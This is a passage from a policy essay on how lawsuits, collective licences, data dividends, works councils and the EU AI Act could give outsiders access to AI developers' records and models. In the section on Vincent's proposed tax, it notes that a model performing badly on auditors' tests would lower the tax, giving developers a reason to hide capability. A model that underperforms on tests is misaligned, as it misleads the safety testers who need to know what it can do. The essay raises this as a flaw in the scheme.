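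Judge Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also held that buying and scanning printed copies was lawful, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He then let the authors sue on behalf of a class that eventually covered 482,460 works. American law normally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic therefore faced possible damages of about $360 million to $72 billion.

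In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Authors could search a public list for their books, which few developers have ever allowed. The settlement covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. It did not require the company to destroy its models. It also did not appoint a monitor or let the authors inspect later training runs, so their access to internal evidence ended with the case.

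Other lawsuits have given plaintiffs more access to developers' systems. When The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI, their experts searched training data on secured computers. A judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the publishers could look for copies of their articles. Outside researchers normally see a much smaller sample of real use. But the users who had those conversations were not parties to the case, and many might have objected to a newspaper's lawyers reading them.

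### Who benefits from the audit?

A royalty audit checks payments. An accountant could confirm every payment from an AI company without learning whether its model helps people make weapons or rejects older job applicants. Some of the records would still be useful to a safety auditor. For example, a list of training sources might show that a medical chatbot was trained on unreliable websites. But commercial contracts usually restrict who may see such records, so the collecting society might be unable to pass the list to a regulator unless the licence expressly allowed it.

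A collecting society could also demand a safety audit. But most societies exist to earn money for creators, so they would struggle to justify taking a lower fee in return for an audit, as would the trustees of a trust that puts income first. Publicly funded societies, or members who care strongly about safety, might accept the lower fee.

Creators are also unrepresentative of the public, and people like Ben may own no copyright in anything a model learned from. A publisher may be happy for a developer to keep its model secret and charge a lot for it, if the developer pays the publisher well. Someone who has posted on forums for years owns copyright in many of those posts, but probably doesn't belong to a society that could license them.

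*Embedding European values in data governance* (Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz, 2021) classifies systems for sharing data by who controls them and who receives the value. It criticises treating data as a commodity and argues for public data commons, in which public bodies look after data for everyone's benefit. Under this classification, an ordinary collecting society would count as institutionally controlled, with mostly private gains. The Māori and African licences come closer to serving a community, although an AI model affects a public far larger than either community.

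### When developers need no permission

The threat to withhold a licence works only against developers that need one. After the *Bartz* ruling, an American developer had a strong reason to buy a book once, scan it and train on it without asking the author. That ruling does not bind other courts, but a company relying on it would see little point in accepting an audit in exchange for a licence.

As DPIIT explains, Singapore's copyright exception lets companies copy works for computational analysis, including commercial AI training, if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and contracts cannot exclude the exception. A Singaporean collecting society could still sell extras such as well-organised files or unpublished material, but it could not credibly threaten to stop a developer from using works it could already access.

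The EU lies in between. Its exception for text and data mining allows commercial use unless rightsholders have reserved their rights, and for online material the reservation must be machine-readable. A study for the European Parliament, cited by DPIIT, criticised this for treating silence as consent and placing most of the burden on small creators. A collecting society can make the right to refuse more effective by reserving rights for all its members at once. But to check whether developers respect the reservation, it needs the same records it hopes to obtain through a licence.

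A court ruling can make it cheaper for a developer to accept a licence with audit terms than to train without one. Suppose a licence costs €10 million, accepting its audit terms costs another €1 million, and a developer that trains without a licence has a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it €40 million. Its expected loss is €8 million, so refusing the licence is cheaper. If a judgment like GEMA's raises the chance of losing to 50%, the expected loss rises to €20 million, and the developer would save money by accepting the licence and its audits. It might save even more by moving its training to Singapore, provided that the countries where it sells the model do not treat the weights themselves as an illegal copy.

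## Would data dividends bring oversight or only money?

A collective licence pays people who own rights in the material a developer uses. A data dividend would pay more people, on the argument that AI companies earn part of their income from data that ordinary people produced. Some proposals would pay each contributor what their data was worth. Others would pay every resident the same amount, or put the money in a public fund that could also pay for services such as schools and health care.

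As with royalties under a collective licence, the way the payments are calculated determines which of a developer's records someone would have to check.

### Data as labour

In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, the technologist Jaron Lanier suggested that companies should pay people for what they contribute online. Lanier, Glen Weyl and colleagues turned this into an economic argument in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff et al., 2018). Technology companies treat data as free, so users have little reason to supply good data and get little of the income from it. A few dominant buyers can keep the price at zero, much as the only employer in a town can keep wages low. Writing for Brookings, the group also presented paid data work as a possible source of income and meaning for people whose jobs disappear. Weyl and Eric Posner made a similar case in their 2018 book *Radical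 Markets*.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues thought the dominant companies might lose in the near term, and looked to competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to put pressure on them. A union of data workers could bargain over inspections as well as pay, as trade unions bargain over workplace safety. But it could settle for money, and Viljoen's objection that paying Adam does nothing for Ben would still apply.

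Someone would also have to work out how much to pay each person. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) starts from the idea that some data contributes more than other data to profitable decisions. One way to measure this is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages how much a person's data adds over every order in which people could have joined the dataset. Suppose two patients have nearly identical records, and either record alone would raise a company's profit by €100. Once the company has both, it loses nothing by deleting one, so a payment based on that loss would give both patients zero. The Shapley value averages the two possible orders. Each patient adds €100 when they join first and nothing when they join second, so each would get €50.

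An exact calculation must consider every possible subset of contributors, and with only 30 people there are more than a billion. Bax offers methods for nearest-neighbour models, which decide by a vote among similar past cases, but large language models do not work that way. The payments may also be unfair. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated several designs in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* and found that seemingly harmless choices could concentrate the money severely or create disparities between demographic groups.

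To verify payments to individual contributors, an outsider would need the dataset, the model and a record of who contributed what. In principle, such payments therefore require more disclosure than any other kind of dividend. They would also require developers to track who wrote everything they train on, which is bad for privacy.

### California's plan and Gyeonggi's payment

In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked staff to develop a "Data Dividend". He said in a speech quoted by the digital rights group EFF that consumers should be able to "share in the wealth that is created from their data". KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data* noted that he gave no hint whether this meant a tax, a refund to customers or something else. Most observers expected regular payments in exchange for personal data, and privacy groups soon promised to oppose them,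 according to the Benton Institute's *Privacy Groups Disturbed by California Governor’s Data-Dividend Plan*.

Researchers who took up the idea of data dividends moved away from individual payments. The *Data Dividends Working Paper* treats data as a collective resource and recommends that California tax companies according to their "data dependence". A plan from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, would charge the firms most dependent on data for each user and spend the money on public goods such as education and broadband.

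The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (2024) reported that nothing came of Newsom's proposal. State legislators later tried to make large platforms pay for news, in one case through a "data extract fee", but those bills also failed.

The South Korean province of Gyeonggi paid a data dividend. It sold data on purchases made with its local currency cards, deducted a processing fee and divided the rest equally among the cardholders. In February 2020, it credited 120 won, about 10 US cents, to each of 360,782 cards whose holders had consented to the use of their data, for a total of about 43 million won, or roughly $36,000 (Gyeonggi Province, 2020). According to Gyeonggi Province's *The virtuous circle of data value* (2020), the buyers could include companies as well as universities and research institutes. The province called the payment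 an exercise in data sovereignty, but it gave cardholders no say in what those buyers did.

### From oil to AI shares

Many recent proposals are modeled more on Alaska, which has invested oil revenue in a public fund for 50 years and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. People qualify by living in the state, so nobody has to calculate what each person contributed.

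A 2023 proposal for an "AI Dividend" applied this approach to AI output. According to RightsTech's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (2023), large technology companies would pay a tiny fee for each word or pixel produced by a model trained on public data. The US Commerce Department would divide the proceeds equally among all residents every few months.

Since then, attention has shifted to owning part of the companies. President Trump called for an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, though not because of AI (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 and might donate shares to start it, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Trump has also discussed government stakes with AI companies, but the White House had released no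 details by July (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

The most detailed plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company, which would halve the existing owners' stake. Congress could then spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and public services.

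Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund would give each person more than $1,000. The arithmetic works, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but it is unclear where the cash would come from. The bill prohibits payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, and some of the best-known companies lose money. OpenAI projects a $14 billion loss for 2026 in internal documents, according to Fortune (2026). If the fund sold shares to make the payments, it would lose the votes attached to them.

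Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI companies built their products on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. But the amount a company owes does not depend on its data. A developer that had paid for every page it trained on would still owe half its shares, and so would a chipmaker that had never trained a large model. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) observed, and companies might challenge it as unconstitutional if it passed.

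### What a 5% royalty would buy

Even a small data dividend could help fund oversight. Suppose the EU charged AI developers a 5% royalty on $20 billion of yearly revenue. That would raise $1 billion a year, or about $2.20 for each of its roughly 450 million residents. Setting aside 1% of the royalty for an audit body would give it $10 million a year and reduce each resident's share by about two cents.

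A budget of $10 million would pay for 40 specialists at a full cost of $250,000 each. Sending out the dividend could easily cost more. At 20 cents per transfer, it would cost $90 million, nine times the audit body's budget. The EU could get far more oversight by keeping some of the money than by paying it all out, and few people would miss even 22 cents.

A royalty on revenue also produces income from developers that make no profit. Fortune put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion in May 2026. A 5% royalty would raise about $2.35 billion, and the 1% of that set aside for audits would be $23.5 million. But money alone would not give auditors access to the developer's records and models. Without a legal right to see them, 40 specialists could do little more than test the public product.

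### What each plan would open to inspection

| Proposal | What sets the charge | Is the charge tied to data? | What someone outside the company could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as labour | The value of each person's data | Yes | Whatever contributors or their union negotiate |
| Data dependence tax | The number of users | Roughly | User numbers, for the tax office |
| Gyeonggi's payment | The sale of card data | Yes | Nothing inside the buyers' systems |
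| AI Dividend of 2023 | The amount of AI output | Only if the model was trained on public data | Output figures and possibly data sources, for the government |
| Sanders's bill | Half the company's shares | No | Internal papers, for publicly appointed directors; voting records, for everyone |

Most of these plans would need an audit of revenue or usage. Like a royalty audit under a collective licence, that audit could leave safety records closed. The AI Dividend might go a little further. A company that refused to pay because it had trained only on private data would have to support that claim, and a government could demand to see the dataset.

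Sanders's bill would probably give public appointees the most access. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder decision but not pass one alone. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when that conflicted with the company's financial interests. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may examine a company's books and records for purposes related to their role. A director with a duty to promote public safety would have a strong case for seeing the results of dangerous-capability tests.

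The public would see much less. The commission would publish its votes every quarter and its directors' positions every year, but the annual report could not be required to include material information that the company had not made public. The bill provides no separate right to audit a model. Directors who found a serious problem could try to stop a release but might be unable to tell the public why.

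Vincent (2026) proposes a tax that would reward disclosure directly. A government would presume that a highly capable AI system owes part of its profits to data people hold in common, such as Wikipedia or public posts. The developer could lower its tax bill by listing its data sources, proving that it obtained them fairly and showing how much it used each one. It would also run experiments, such as training a model without a particular source, to show which data produced which abilities. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and the tax authority would set the rules.

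In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion in excess profits and the government presumes that half came from common data. If the developer can show that half of the relevant data came from licensed or otherwise acceptable sources, the taxable amount falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. At an assumed tax rate of 20%, the developer would save $500 million a year. That is a much stronger incentive to open training records than any single person could offer, but a developer that valued secrecy more than the savings could pay the full tax and keep its records closed.

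The tax also depends on how capable the auditors think a model is, so a developer would pay less tax if its model performed badly on their tests. Safety testers need to know the most a model can do, and this tax would give developers a reason to hide it. Vincent recognises that measuring capability is hard and that the scheme would fail if companies captured the auditors. No government has adopted the tax.

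### Would people who get paid demand oversight?

A dividend might create a large group of voters who watch AI companies closely. Alaskans defended theirs in a 1999 advisory vote, when about 83% of voters opposed using part of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget. But they were protecting a payment, and the vote is no evidence that dividends make people more interested in inspecting oil companies.

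Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reported in July that most Americans thought AI firms should hand over half their stock. This support does not show that people would accept smaller payments in exchange for stricter oversight. MoveOn's *Tell Congress* (2026), a petition for Sanders's bill, opens with billionaires' profits and the money Americans could receive.

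People who depend on AI income might even oppose oversight. If Sanders's commission blocked a dangerous model and the fund lost 10% of its value, each person's yearly payment would fall by about $100. A $2.20 royalty would not create that pressure, but few people would defend it.

A government that owns part of an AI company faces a similar conflict. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that such a stake would give Washington a financial incentive to help the company grow. DeHaven argues that a government cannot regulate neutrally a company it partly owns. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that companies could use the government's directors on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth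 fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government to own a stake partly as protection against regulation.

This objection is strongest against a stake without safety duties. The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it has an interest in AI companies' success even without owning shares. Sanders's bill at least requires the public's directors to put safety and the bill's other goals ahead of returns. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls this self-defeating, because a company that acts against its financial interests will struggle to fill the fund. Less money in the fund would be a real loss, but a public that wanted oversight might accept it.

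A dividend puts a price on privacy if people must consent to data collection to receive it. An equal payment to every resident lets people refuse without losing money. Gyeonggi paid only people who had consented, although 120 won was unlikely to persuade anyone.

Experiments suggest that the price people accept for their data depends heavily on how the choice is presented. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card and offered to exchange it for a $12 card that would link purchases to their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card, and only about one in ten of them gave up $2 to become anonymous. A company that made data collection the default and paid a small dividend for it could therefore report that nearly everyone had agreed.

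## What access do workers' representatives get?

Workers' representatives often have a right to question the employer, whereas a data dividend gives its recipients only money. In much of Europe, employees can elect a works council to represent them, and the law requires the employer to inform and consult it. Legislators have extended these duties to the algorithms that assign work, set pay and monitor staff. The representatives hold these rights themselves, so nobody has to gather hundreds of individual requests.

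### What platforms must disclose

The most detailed rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms.

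A platform must disclose which automated systems it uses, what data they process, and what kinds of decisions they make or support. For decision-making systems, it must also disclose the main parameters, their relative importance, and its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing to pay.

If a delivery company ranked riders for each job mainly by distance, then by customer rating and by how many recent offers they accepted, it would have to disclose all three factors and how much each matters. Under the directive, representatives could ask whether turning down jobs leads to fewer offers, which the Oxford audit of Uber could not determine.

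Individual workers get a short version of this information by their first working day and can request the full one. Representatives get the full version before a system comes into use, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever they ask. National authorities can also demand it.

Platforms must also tell representatives how many people work through them and, on request, those people's average hours and income. Averages can hide variation, as they did with Uber's share of fares, so representatives who want more detail may still need workers to pool their records. The directive makes pooling easier by requiring platforms to provide free tools for exporting personal data, including ratings, and to send the data directly to a third party if the worker asks.

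### Assessments, consultation and experts

Outsiders rarely see the data protection impact assessments that companies write under the GDPR. But when a platform assesses its automated systems, it must seek the views of workers and their representatives, and must give the representatives the assessment.

At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. It must involve the representatives in the evaluation and send them the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or dropping it.

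The platform must consult representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes how it uses one. Consultation is an exchange of views, so the platform can go ahead even if the representatives object. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice if they need one to examine the plan. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as the costs are proportionate.

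That threshold could cause disputes, because a platform with 100 office staff and 5,000 riders whom it treats as self-employed might argue that it has only 100 workers. Representatives of people who really are self-employed can receive the written information, the impact assessment and the evaluation results, but only for the purpose of protecting personal data, and only if national law provides for such representatives. The directive does not entitle them to consultation or an expert. Representatives' rights therefore depend heavily on whether the people they represent count as employees. The directive presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise.

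Data protection regulators enforce the rules on automated systems and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. Courts can order a platform to produce relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

### Four states met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to an EUobserver count cited in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Lithuania's parliament passed its law on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (ELTA, *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, 2026). The changes apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Italy's decree took effect on the day of the deadline (Sky TG24, *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo*, 2026).

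About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the upper house of Germany's parliament had called on the government to produce one in time.

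In a country that has missed the deadline, a rider generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The Commission can take the government to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistleblower directive late. Trade unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The directive bars governments from using it to justify reducing the protection platform workers already have.

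It is too early to know what representatives will obtain under the new laws. Spain and Germany have had rules on AI at work since 2021.

### Spain's right to the parameters

Works councils in Spain are entitled to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms and AI systems that affect decisions about working conditions or access to jobs (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2021). The rule came into force in August 2021 as part of a law on delivery riders. *Spain*, a policy case study by Healthy Workplaces, describes it as the first right to algorithmic transparency in national regulation.

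The rule also applies outside delivery companies. For example, a bank that uses AI to sort job applications has the same duty to its works council. Opponents of the law argued before the Constitutional Court that such a general duty was "extravagant" in legislation about one sector (BOE, 2023), but the rule remains in force.

This duty to inform is less specific than the directive about when a company must provide the information, and it does not require the company to pay for an expert. A works council could receive a list of parameters and be unable to tell whether anything important was missing. The trade union confederation CCOO argues that EU case law rules out treating the duty as a formality, and that representatives must get information they can understand, verify and use to challenge a decision. It also argues that trade secrecy does not automatically justify withholding information.

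The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling supports the point about secrecy, but it concerned one person's right of access under the GDPR. In exceptional cases, Spanish labour law lets a company withhold commercial secrets from its works council if disclosure could, on objective criteria, hinder the company's operations. Representatives may therefore have to go to court to find out whether a refusal is justified.

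### Germany's power to say no

German works councils have a weaker claim to an algorithm's exact parameters but more power over whether an employer can use it. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI and supply the necessary documents. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI to do its job, so the council no longer has to prove that it needs one. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides must agree on who it will be and what the work will cost. If they can't agree, a labour court can decide.

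The council also has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, so the employer may not introduce such a system without the council's agreement. The courts apply this right even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone, so it covers much ordinary office software. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair.

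This gives the council leverage as well as information. Suppose a company expects a new scheduling system to save it €50,000 a month. A six-month dispute would cost it €300,000 in lost savings, so it has good reason to show the council its test results or accept limits on the system's use. The leverage is limited because the conciliation committee can approve a system that the council dislikes.

| | Platform Work Directive | Spain | Germany |
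|---|---|---|---|
| Which employers? | Digital labour platforms | Employers with a works council or similar representatives | Employers with a works council |
| What must they disclose? | Data, main parameters and their relative importance | Parameters, rules and instructions | Plans to use AI, with the necessary documents |
| Who pays for an expert? | The platform, if it has more than 250 workers in the country | The rule does not provide for one | The employer |
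| Can representatives hold up a system? | No | No | Yes, if it can monitor workers |

### What representatives have obtained

In 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. The trade unions that brought the case did not know exactly how the algorithm worked, and Deliveroo did not fully explain it in court. The unions still proved discrimination, largely from how the system treated riders, but Deliveroo had already stopped using it by the time of the ruling.

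In 2022, Italy began requiring employers to inform unions about automated systems. Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, did not give unions the information they asked for, and in June 2023 a court in Palermo held that this was anti-union conduct and ordered the company to provide the information. In May 2023, the Italian government had narrowed the requirement by exempting systems protected by trade secrets.

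The directive's transparency rules contain no general exemption of that kind, so platforms in Italy should now find it harder to refuse. But its consultation rules follow an older directive, under which an employer may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business. Platforms will probably rely on that exception when representatives ask for more than the directive's list requires.

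There is little public evidence of what Spanish works councils have received. In 2021 the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with CCOO and another large union, UGT, that created a joint committee on algorithms. The parties renewed it in 2025, but a lack of algorithmic transparency is still a problem in the delivery sector. German councils usually record what they win in written agreements with the employer. An agreement may, for example, prohibit managers from using a system's data to discipline staff. Employers rarely publish these agreements, so it is hard to tell how often councils see a supplier's test results.

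### Why employers have to answer

A works council already exists when a dispute begins, so unlike the Oxford researchers, it does not need to recruit volunteers before asking about a system. Its members can also compare this year's answers with last year's.

An employer also has to deal with whatever works council its staff elect, whereas an AI developer can ignore a data trust whose data it does not need. German law protects council members from ordinary dismissal, and the directive prohibits platforms from dismissing people for using their rights, so representatives can ask awkward questions at less personal risk.

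Individual workers have little reason to help pay for an expert, because they would benefit from the findings even if they didn't contribute. If an expert charges €20,000 to examine a system that manages 2,000 riders, the cost is only €10 per rider, but a collection might still fall short. A rule that makes the employer pay solves this problem.

These advantages depend on workers having representatives. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, although large companies usually have one. Where platform workers have no representatives, the directive requires the platform to inform them directly about new systems, but they have nobody to consult an expert or negotiate for them.

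### Beyond the employer

Even a strong works council usually deals only with the organisation that employs its members, which may not control the algorithm. After Spain passed its law in 2021, Glovo continued to use self-employed riders, according to EUobserver, so they had no works council at Glovo to receive the information. When Glovo later moved to employing riders, it left some of the work to subcontractors. A subcontractor's works council can question the subcontractor, but Glovo runs the app. The directive requires states to give subcontracted workers the same level of protection as those who deal directly with the platform. Bronowicka and Kocher would go further and ban subcontracted labour in German food delivery.

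A works council may have even less influence over the developer of an underlying AI model, as a case in Hamburg shows. An employer allowed its staff to use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own private accounts, and the works council asked the labour court to stop this. The court refused in January 2024. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer could not see those records and so was not using ChatGPT to monitor anyone. The council therefore had no right to a joint say on that ground, and German labour law gave it no claim against OpenAI.

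Some pressure may still reach developers indirectly. A platform that builds its dispatch system on another company's model has to disclose the main parameters, so it has a reason to demand documentation from the supplier before signing a contract. A large platform might get it, but a small employer that buys a standard chatbot subscription would have little bargaining power. The directive does not oblige the developer to provide anything or to let the representatives' expert inspect the model.

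The directive can also apply to part of a developer's supply chain. Some online platforms pay people to label training data or rate a chatbot's answers, and the directive would cover such a platform if it used automated systems to manage workers in the EU. The workers' representatives could learn how the platform allocates tasks and calculates pay, but they would have no right to learn what the developer did with the labels or how the finished model performed in safety tests.

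Representatives also have a duty to the workforce, not to the public. A works council at a bank might negotiate good safeguards for employees and pay little attention to customers denied loans by the same software. The council may also have to keep what it learns confidential, so a regulator or a rejected customer might never hear of a fault it found.

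## Which transparency and audit duties do not depend on data rights?

A legislature can place transparency and audit duties directly on AI developers, whoever has rights in the data. This avoids the question of whom to represent, which arises in collective bargaining because a works council bargains for an employer's staff and a collecting society for its members. Drug regulation similarly requires a manufacturer to show the regulator its trial results before selling a drug, whether or not anyone has a claim to the ingredients.

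### The case for regulating the developer

A developer could train a model only on text that it licensed, commissioned or generated with its earlier models. No author could then sue for infringement, and few people could make a useful GDPR request, but the model might still help someone build a weapon. Such models may become more common as developers replace human writing with synthetic data, and data rights would then apply to less of the training data.

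Many of the people a model harms have no data in its training set. A 52-year-old job applicant needs to know how a hiring tool treats people her age, and a legislature can require a test of this without asking whose CVs trained the tool. Cen and Alur showed that an auditor has to examine the model anyway.

A statutory duty also does not require anyone to organise, whereas a data strike fails if too few people join. A collecting society may give up an audit in return for a higher fee, but a developer cannot avoid a statutory duty by paying contributors more. The weakness is that the public has to rely on the legislature to choose the right duties and on an agency to enforce them.

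### What the EU requires developers to publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each model's training content. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and covers open-source models too. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

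The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies the model and gives the amount of training data in broad ranges. In the second, it lists its sources, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The field for scraped websites is probably the most useful to outsiders. A large provider is supposed to list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. If it scraped two million websites, the list would have 200,000 names, and a member of a patients' forum could check whether the forum was among them. The list would not show whether the provider had kept a particular post.

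Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, welcomed the range of sources covered but criticised the loss of detail. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* mainly objects that the AI Office accepted approximate ranges instead of exact figures. The highest band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", a token being a word or part of one, so a developer that used 11 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one that used 100 trillion.

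### Grading the first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 measures for judging these summaries, ranging from whether the provider gives its name to the details of its data sources. It scores each measure as 0, 0.5 or 1, gives more weight to the important ones, and averages the results into two scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures how easily people can find and understand it.

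By 12 January 2026 they had found only five summaries. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had published none.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

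Microsoft's document lacked the official title, and the researchers were unsure whether the company intended it as the legal summary. In the field on whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The section on users' data was missing.

These scores measure the quality of the providers' written summaries. The researchers did not inspect the training data, so a provider could score well with a neat but false summary. Bria AI had less to explain than the others because it trained only on licensed data. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it, which is a weaker test of reliability than having two people score separately. These limitations probably do not explain the gap between Apertus and Phi-4. The study also shows that a small organisation can complete the template properly, although an open research project has fewer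 secrets to protect than a company like OpenAI.

### What the large developers have published since

The duty to provide the summary carried no penalty in its first year, because the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not complied in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026).

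Companies published more summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80, and the Lab had graded 64 of them. All six companies that had published nothing in January now have at least one summary. More models had come out in the meantime, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines had a large effect.

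The quality of the summaries has improved much less. None of the six companies has a grade above C+ for either transparency or usefulness, and every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small French developer, earned an A+ for both. The Lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one, including OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. That list is preliminary, and some providers may argue that a summary for a related model is enough.

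AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers found them almost by accident. Providers said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which of its dated collections they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, which does not establish whether it did. No provider had named the websites it scraped.

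OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) has the same problem. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "region-specific portals" and "community and general-interest sites". Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names. In the boxes for whether it licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" and described broad partnerships.

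Even so, a careful reader can spot an apparent discrepancy in OpenAI's dates. The company dates its scraped data from about March 2013, more than two years before it was founded, but in its disclosure under Californian law, it puts the start of its data collection around 2018. Both dates could be right if someone else collected the older pages, but the only crawler OpenAI names is its own. A journalist could ask the company to explain the difference, and a regulator could require an answer.

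Large developers have a reason to stay vague about their training data, since each source they name could lead to a copyright claim. Lawsuits can force them to disclose more, but even those disclosures may be incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reported that a US judge found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period.

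### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can obtain more than the public summary. Under Article 91 it can demand the technical documentation developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. If that is not enough, or if the Office is investigating a serious risk to the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. The developer must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. Under Article 93 the Office can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

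Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models that pose this risk must also test them for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents, so the Office can ask about dangers that data protection regulators' audits usually don't cover.

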